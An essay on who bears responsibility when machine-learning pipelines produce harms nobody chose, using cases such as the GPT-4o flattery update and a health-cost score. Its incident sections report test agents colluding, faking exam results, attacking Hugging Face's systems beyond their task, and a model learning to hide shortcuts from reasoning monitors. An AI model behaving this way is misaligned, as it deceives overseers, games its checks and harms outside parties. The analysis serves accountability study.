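# Responsibility for harms that no individual chose in machine-learning pipelines

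## How a machine-learning pipeline produces behaviour nobody chose

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, pick a numerical goal, and let a computer adjust millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program scores well on that goal. They do not write out what the program should do in each case. Spam filters, credit-scoring tools and chatbots are all made this way. When such a system harms somebody, often none of the people who built it chose the behaviour that caused the harm. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what follows from that, partly because they are answering different questions: who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who has to pay, and whose job it should have been to prevent it.

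Who is responsible for a harm depends on how the behaviour that caused it arose. A machine-learning pipeline is the sequence from choosing an objective and data, through training and evaluation, to release and monitoring. People make decisions throughout, but some steps are automated. In these, the developer keeps parameters, model versions or data based on a score rather than on anyone's judgement of the behaviour.

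### From objective to release

The first step is to choose an objective. A company may want its chatbot to be helpful, but helpfulness can't be measured directly, so the team measures something else in its place, called a proxy metric. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta chose the "Love reaction", a heart that users can attach to a chatbot's reply, as a proxy for satisfaction. People made this choice, and Han, Chen and colleagues write that such choices often begin with "vibes". The team checked the proxy afterwards and found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearted replies was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

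The Meta team then assembled a set of a million examples. Only about one reply in a thousand had received a heart, so the team raised the share of hearted replies to a tenth. They also noticed that users seldom heart a refusal, even a proper one, so a model trained on hearts learns to score refusals lower. A light filter barely helped, and the team chose to leave the data mostly as it was and rely on a separate safety score to counteract the bias.

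People make few of the decisions during training. The Meta team used the hearts to build a reward model, which estimates how likely a reply is to receive a heart. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward models scored them, and the training procedure shifted the parameters towards the highest-scoring reply, over roughly ten thousand steps. No person judged the individual replies, but people did set the weights on the scores, at 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, which gave three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, attributes the model's eventual behaviour to the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting.

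The team must now choose among several candidate versions. A candidate usually has to pass a launch gate, which is a check before release. Some gates use only a score. Han and colleagues found that the average predicted-heart score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the real change in hearts across ten earlier versions, and they recommend using it, together with other checks, to decide whether to block a release. OpenAI describes combining test sets and safety evaluations with hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and report how it feels to use.

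The next step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares their reactions. Meta tested all three versions this way, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. But the share of its replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, it sometimes ended conversations that the user had not finished, and its helpfulness score dropped by 16 percent. Nobody at Meta had asked for the goodbyes. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned this pattern during training.

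A person or a committee formally decides which model to release, but if a committee always releases the model with the highest score, the score determines the choice. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, may release it to its own users or pass it to a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital that buys a scan reader. Either way, the developer stores users' reactions, which become data for the next round.

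### Five versions and one missing column

Little has to go wrong for a pipeline to produce behaviour nobody chose. In a hypothetical case, a company has five versions of a chatbot and lets a sample of users click to approve the replies they like. A reply counts as flattering if, without good reason, it praises the user or endorses their plan.

| Version | Replies approved | Replies that flatter |
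|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 5% |
| B | 63% | 6% |
| C | 64% | 9% |
| D | 66% | 14% |
| E | 68% | 22% |

The company measures approval but not flattery. Its rule is to release the version with the highest approval, so it releases E, which flatters users in 22 out of 100 replies. Version A would have done so in 5. Nobody discussed flattery at any meeting or voted for it.

If someone had filled in the last column and added a launch gate that blocked any version above 10 percent, the same rule would have led to C, with approval four points lower than E's. E was selected from the five versions based on its score, but people had chosen the score and the rule and had left the last column blank.

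The next round of training is likely to make the flattery worse. Suppose users approve 90 percent of E's flattering replies, which make up 22 percent of its output. Approved flattering replies are then 0.22 × 0.90, or 19.8 percent, of everything E writes. Approved replies of all kinds make up 68 percent, so flattery's share of them is 19.8 ÷ 68, or about 29 percent. A team that trains its next model on approved replies is therefore using material with a higher proportion of flattery than E's own output.

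The assumption that people approve of flattery is realistic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 participants read replies from, or chatted with, either a flattering model or a more candid one about a quarrel. Those who got flattery became surer they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they rated the replies as better and trusted the model more. The 2025 preprint of the same title put the gap in rated quality at about 9 percent. Clicks of approval therefore measure help and flattery together, so selecting strongly for them selects for both. The best-known real case of this is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days.

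In practice, teams track more than one metric, as Meta's did. This makes behaviour nobody chose less likely but doesn't rule it out, because no list of metrics covers every behaviour.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the invented case, the pipeline favours flattery because it raises the score. Behaviour can also get through when it has no effect on the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard treatment of this problem. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples the team set aside for testing, from the same source as the training data). Which model it returns then depends on details that engineers settle for convenience or leave to chance, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the parameters'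 starting values.

The simplest illustration in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a five-day illness gives 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a ten-day illness. Both fit the early counts, but their predictions diverge later. The paper shows two such fits, identical on the observed data, whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fit the computer returned depended on the value of D at which it started searching.

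Larger models behaved in the same way. The group trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All of them scored close to 75.9 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which also differed only in their seed, performed similarly on familiar cameras but varied more on a camera type absent from their training. The result closest to an ordinary social harm came from language models that judge how similar two sentences are. Their test scores ran from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for various occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ran from 0.3 to 0.7. A team choosing among these models by test score would have had almost no idea how closely its model's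 gender associations followed the real shares.

These models date from 2020, and the evidence on today's chatbots is less settled. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while small ones never do. Seeds should therefore matter less in larger models, at least for average word-by-word predictions, though the agreement was weaker for rare words. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small model given the same extra training could end with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the seed.

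Training data, like seeds, can create hidden differences between models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained language model and varied only the last stretch of text used to train each one. After identical instruction training, the six scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then trained all six in the same way on pairs of preferred and dispreferred replies. The refusal rate fell by 32 points in the copy whose last stretch was ordinary web text, and by 24 points in the copy whose last stretch was safety material. The models had only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the effect faded as the final stretch became a smaller part of the whole. Still, a pre-release check after instruction training would have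 passed both copies and rated them about equally.

Responsibility depends partly on which of the two mechanisms was at work. If a proxy rewards flattery, retraining will produce flattery again, and anyone who thinks about the incentive can predict it. If a fault does not affect the score, it may appear in one training run and not in the next, and only a test aimed at that fault will find it. In the second case it is much harder to argue that the developer should have expected the particular failure, though since 2020 it has been easy to argue that they should have expected failures of this kind.

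### Four things "nobody chose it" can mean

People who say that nobody chose a harmful behaviour may mean that *nobody intended it*, either as an aim or as a means to one. This is true of the flattery in the five-version company, and it will be true of most similar cases.

People who say that nobody chose a behaviour may mean that nobody foresaw it. This is a separate claim and often a weaker one. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve their users' well-being, calls flattery a "predictable failure mode" of training on approval. A researcher at the company may have predicted exactly how the model would behave. Even if nobody there did, one can still ask whether they should have.

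A third meaning is that *nobody decided with that result in view*. Suppose the researcher foresaw the flattery and wrote a memo about it, but the manager who released E never opened it. Then nobody weighed the flattery when deciding to release E. If the manager had instead seen the 22% in the full table and released E anyway for the sake of the approval figure, the manager would have accepted the flattery without intending it. Meta's goodbyes were a by-product of training until the team counted them. After that, any release of the heavily weighted version would have been a decision to accept them.

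Last, the phrase may mean that *nobody alone could have prevented the harm*. This sense concerns power and can be false when the other three are true. If the manager could have held E back with one signature, the claim is false, however innocent the manager's state of mind. The claim may be true where every relevant choice needed five departments to agree, even if all five foresaw the harm.

A company that establishes the first claim has not established any of the others, but public statements after an incident tend to conflate the claims.

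### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is just as ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts its uses with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An ordinary road accident can show how these uses differ.

A bakery's delivery van fails to brake and hits a cyclist. The driver did nothing wrong and could not have known about the brakes. A mechanic on the bakery's staff had skipped the inspection and signed the form anyway. The fleet manager, whose job includes keeping the vans safe, had scheduled the inspection properly and had no reason to doubt the signature. A new managing director joined the week after the crash.

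The driver and the mechanic both bear *causal responsibility*. Porter and colleagues use a broad test, under which a cause is any necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the approval metric, the release rule and the missing flattery check were all causes of version E's effects on its users.

The fleet manager had *role responsibility*, a duty held in advance because of one's position. The mechanic had a narrower duty and failed in it, so the mechanic is the one with *blameworthiness*, meaning that they deserve moral criticism for the outcome. Porter and colleagues hold that a person who causes harm is blameworthy only if they could have acted otherwise, were in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a general standard of care.

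The bakery will probably have to pay. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Many legal systems make employers pay for the negligence of their staff, even if the employers chose and supervised those staff carefully. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same scheme to safety-critical systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution.

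And the new director, who contributed nothing to the crash, must appear before the safety inspector and explain it. That is *accountability*, the duty to explain and to answer. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take this sense from the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an accountable party owes explanations to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The party may be someone with no direct responsibility for the harm, picked out by rank or by the ability to explain. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for deserving blame, a frequent source of crossed wires.)

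In the company that released version E, some kinds of responsibility are easy to assign. Engineers, managers and approving users were all among the causes, and a chief executive can be made to explain what happened. Role responsibility is harder to assign, because nobody's job description covered flattery. Porter and colleagues recognise that an organisation may never have assigned the relevant duty, but they add that people can still fail to take the care that everyone owes to others. Whoever defined the jobs may be to blame for leaving that duty out.

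## What incident reports show about who decided what

Outsiders rarely see a company's table of model versions or learn who left a column blank, so they rely on what the company publishes afterwards, leaks, lawsuits and the occasional independent study. Five questions help identify the people behind a model's behaviour: what the pipeline selected, which score it used, who set that score, what warnings they had, and who could have stopped it. The record is most complete for two incidents at OpenAI, in April 2025 and July 2026.

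### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of what went wrong. The chatbot ran on the model GPT-4o, and in the year since the model's launch OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such an update, teams often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model.

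OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and eager agreement). The company offers this as an early assessment and gives no measurements for the separate changes. If this is right, testing each change alone could not have revealed the problem.

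In the launch checks, the combined model did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but nobody had yet added that research to the launch process.

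Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to these few testers' unease, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

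In its own account, OpenAI says little about how it chose this version over others. The New York Times reported some of the missing detail that November, in an investigation The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

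Inside the company, the winning version was called HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation. The company overruled Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language.

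The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified sycophancy before the launch, which matters for blame. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem, Khaleej Times reports. Both could be true if the channel ran alongside the formal testing and nobody brought its conclusions to the people deciding on the launch. If the people who approved the launch knew what the channel was about, they knowingly accepted that specific risk. If they had heard only that the model felt off, they overrode a vaguer doubt, which is easier to excuse.

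The Star reports that in March, a month before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails must have concerned earlier versions of the chatbot. They were therefore a warning about the product's general direction, and going back to the previous version would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

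OpenAI could have stopped the update on 24 April, because it already had the power it used to withdraw the model within days. Which person or committee approved the launch is still not public. OpenAI writes "we" throughout its account, and the reporting on return rates shows which metrics influenced the decision but not who made it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

The second incident took place during testing and affected people who were not customers. It involved Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using an exam called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, which means they had software tools and worked through long tasks without supervision. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a string of data, called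 a flag, as proof. OpenAI had cut the test environment off from the internet. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market.

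The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Many noted in their reasoning that taking part was outside their task.

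Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They held these flags back because they had read the exam's published description and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, which is a stranger motive than the first news reports suggested. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the exam included no such check, and the flags would have passed.

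OpenAI gives a different motive in its technical report, writing that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. The outside explanation seems better supported, since the agents already had the flags. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack anyone to get one.

#### Where the behaviour came from

An exam does not change a model's parameters, so the selection had to happen earlier, in training. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found several behaviours that the reward had strengthened. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which its interface did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both received a positive reward. In one of the runs that produced the research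 model, this kind of tampering became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI had set these rewards, but some of the pressure came from mistakes. In May, for example, it gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent could not reach. Nobody had meant to make the task impossible. OpenAI says it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training.

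The exam had a similar flaw. Its creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 percent of the exam but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work far longer than its commercial products allow, and agents that could work longer were more likely to reach the board.

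Leaving out the usual safeguards also contributed to the incident. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI ran the exam with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial coding product, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. OpenAI had a reason to test without safeguards that block cyberattacks, since they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. It is less clear that it also needed to leave out instructions to stay within bounds.

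#### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. The dates below come from the company's report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report's account of May mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the exam and to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
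| 5 July | After the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and added restrictions |
| 7 July | No new alert | Tests of this kind resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | They investigated and stopped the exam |

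The attack on Hugging Face falls between the last two rows, and no alert at OpenAI caught it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably the intruders.

The decision of 7 July looks harder to defend than that of 27 June, which has attracted the most attention, including in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 7 July, responders knew that agents had taken over a service they were only supposed to use, and the fixes were a day or two old. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had traced the June alert to that board, but this knowledge had not reached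 the people with the most authority to act on it.

Whoever allowed the tests to restart could have prevented this particular intrusion by keeping them paused, though a longer pause would not have removed the habits that training had strengthened. Agents set up a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI does not say who allowed the restart, but it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

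### An accidental penalty at Google

People at OpenAI had chosen the scores, but in a case at Google, the score itself was partly a mistake. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

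The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

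This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so it harmed no users. Nobody at Google had chosen to reward silence or penalise the reasoning. But Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that models penalised for what they write in their reasoning can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

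An accident is a weaker excuse when a similar one has happened before. Anthropic has reported that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the written reasoning of its Claude Mythos model to the reward calculation. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, smaller error of the same sort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error.

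### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the classic study of a badly chosen proxy metric, examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for a programme with additional nurses and appointments. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider the programme.

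The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for the white patients.

The software estimated how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its estimates were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even when it predicted their costs correctly. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of automatic referrals rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

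To test how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the software then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of illness among Black patients by 84 percent.

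The maker chose cost as the target, as was common in the industry, and the hospital chose how to use the score. Either could have run the researchers' first comparison, since the hospital already held the records. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone considered doing so.

### What people had chosen

Nobody in these four cases wanted or chose the harmful trait. But people at OpenAI decided to reward thumbs-up clicks, and people at a software company decided to predict costs. People also decided to launch GPT-4o, restart the tests on 7 July and buy the health score.

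The missing test is harder to classify. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, so leaving it out of the launch tests was at least a decision about priorities. At the hospital, people may simply not have thought of the test. The word "choice" doesn't fit both omissions well, although in each case someone had the power to run the test.

Google's penalty is the clearest exception, because the selection pressure was an accident. The Hugging Face case is partly an exception too, because it involved impossible tasks. But although OpenAI could not have known in advance which tasks would be broken, it could be fairly sure that some would be, and that a model under pressure to finish them might be rewarded for cheating. Google's mistake did no harm outside the company because nobody released the model. Even when the selection is accidental, harm usually still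 depends on a deliberate decision, such as the decision to release a model.

### What the reports leave out

Companies wrote most of the evidence on three of these cases, and their accounts can change quickly. In its first post about GPT-4o, OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention until the longer post of 2 May that testers had doubts and that it had decided to launch anyway. The Slack channel and the emails to Altman became public only when employees talked to the Times, more than six months later. Those employees were recalling events from months before, and some had left the company, so their version needs checking as well, but nobody can check it against documents that OpenAI has not published.

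The report on Hugging Face is far more detailed, at 37 pages, and much of it is unflattering to OpenAI. However, most of that detail concerns machines, with little about management. OpenAI states that the report covers technical lessons and that a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents is continuing. One would expect that review to explain who let the tests resume, and on what information. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

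Outside investigators can correct some of this, within limits that the company sets. Federal investigators examined the fatal Uber crash of 2018 under their own legal powers, whereas METR's staff investigated OpenAI by agreement. Wijk and colleagues report that they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI had investigated itself. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, after the May and June warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

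Published reports also don't show how common such incidents are. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them at most.

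The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The totals depend on what counts as losing control. An agent that reads one forbidden web page and 700 agents that attack a company could each count as one incident.

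Public incident databases usually name the organisations alleged to have built and used a system, but they rarely show who chose the metric or approved the release, because the press reports behind the entries rarely cover those decisions. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news stories and public submissions, so it records what somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Users spotted ChatGPT's flattery within days because they could see it on their screens. Patients whom the health score passed over had no way of knowing, and it took a study of almost 50,000 people to find the pattern. A count of entries reflects publicity as well as frequency, and it cannot give the rate of incidents, because nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble.

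According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would mainly ask what drove the model's behavior and how its training and use had produced that drive. They could answer both questions fully without finding out who approved the training run.

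## The problem of many hands

Knowing who approved a training run or a launch does not show whether that person deserves blame. If fifty people each did something small and fairly sensible that together caused harm, an outsider could know all fifty names and still not know whom to criticise. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but the term has since spread to companies and software.

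Thompson rejects two common ways of dealing with the problem. Under the hierarchical model, the blame falls on whoever is at the top. This always identifies someone, but leaders can't control everything their subordinates do, and a leader who "accepts full responsibility" often faces few consequences and ends the search for anyone else at fault. Under the collective model, the blame falls on everyone together, or on the organisation as a whole. This treats the official who argued against a decision as no less guilty than the one who pushed it through.

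Thompson prefers to judge officials individually, holding each responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a later version of the article, he notes that these degrees of responsibility need not match the shares of compensation that a court might order.

On the hierarchical answer, Sam Altman would be to blame for the GPT-4o update simply because he runs OpenAI. OpenAI's own account uses "we", which is close to the collective answer. Thompson's approach would require finding out who overruled the Model Behavior team, what those people had heard, and what else they could have done.

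### A stricter definition

Thompson's problem is partly the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use the term "problem of many hands" more narrowly in a 2015 book. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they apply it only when the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can. Other philosophers call the lack of a responsible member a responsibility void. The narrower definition assumes that a group can be morally responsible, which is disputed.

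*The Problem of Many Hands*, from an engineering course at TU Delft in the Netherlands, uses an invented example in which a promising new material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and a cleaner dies. Four people's actions led to the death, but the course concludes that none of them is individually responsible.

Whether such a case fits the strict definition depends on what the four could have learned from one another. If one knew about the material, another knew about the washing powder, and they had ample opportunity to share this, we could fault the group for not connecting the two facts. If nobody could have found out, the death was an accident, and the group isn't responsible either.

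The GPT-4o update is clearly a case of many hands in Thompson's sense, but it is a case in the stricter sense only if everyone who took part has a good excuse.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

The case for excusing everybody can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, knew or should have known that it might happen, had enough control to act otherwise, and did something wrong.
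2. In a machine-learning pipeline, everyone who contributes to a harm fails at least one of these conditions.
3. So no individual is to blame for the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute the first premise, which matches Porter and colleagues' test for blameworthiness. Wrongdoing is one of the conditions because people sometimes cause foreseeable harm for good reason, as surgeons do.

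The second premise is the doubtful one. It covers everyone, so one person without an excuse is enough to refute it. For the GPT-4o update, the likely excuses look like this:

| Contributor | Best excuse | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Users who clicked thumbs-up | They did nothing wrong and couldn't know what their clicks would teach the model | Well |
| Engineers who added the thumbs-up reward | The change looked good when tested alone | Fairly well, though flattery is a known risk of rewarding approval |
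| Model Behavior team | They objected and lost | Well, if their objection reached the people deciding |
| Staff who chose the launch tests | They may have lacked the time or authority to add a test for sycophancy | Unclear |
| Whoever approved the launch | The numbers were good, and formal testing had not flagged sycophancy | Poorly |

The approvers are the best candidates for blame, so the truth of the second premise depends on whether they are to blame. Their excuse could rest on any of the four conditions.

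People involved in a harmful decision might say that they made no difference. Suppose a committee of five approved the launch unanimously when three votes would have been enough. If any one member had voted no, the launch would still have been approved by four votes to one. No single vote was a but-for cause, meaning something without which the outcome would not have happened. If only but-for causes counted, nobody who voted for the launch would have caused it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the everyday version of this excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it excuses all the others. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient to bring about the outcome. Any three of the five votes were enough, and each of those three was needed for a majority, so all five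 members helped to cause the launch.

The approvers might also say that they did not know. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In his view, executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. If a company gives a drilling crew strong reasons to finish quickly, a competent manager will expect some members to neglect safety. The GPT-4o update rewarded thumbs-up clicks, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. One could expect anyone approving the update to ask whether the new version flattered people, even if they had never heard of the Slack channel.

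Lack of control looks like an even weaker excuse. Thompson points out that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked all their options, so we have to ask which options they realistically had. Competition may have pressed OpenAI to keep updating ChatGPT, but it did not stop anyone from holding this version back for a week while the testers worked out what felt wrong.

It is harder to judge whether the approvers did anything wrong. They had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few testers. Reasonable people sometimes trust the wrong evidence, and when OpenAI later called the decision wrong, it admitted an error but not carelessness. But the company's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, the doubts came from testers whose judgement OpenAI had asked for, and waiting would have done little harm. On the public evidence, the approvers probably did something wrong,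 though perhaps nothing very serious. If so, the second premise is false for this case.

A modest error of judgement still exposed a very large number of people to a flattering chatbot. Thompson accepts that the total blame due to individuals can fall well short of the harm an organisation does. Part of his response is to describe outcomes more precisely. In this case, no single person made ChatGPT flatter its users, but a fairly small group decided to launch the flattering version despite the testers' doubts, and another group, possibly overlapping, left sycophancy out of the launch tests.

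#### Known faults that nobody fixed

Thompson's other response is to look at how the organisation worked. People who know that a process is faulty and could change it, but don't, are responsible for the harm that follows, even when many others contributed. At OpenAI, somebody had set up a launch process with no test for sycophancy, or could have added one.

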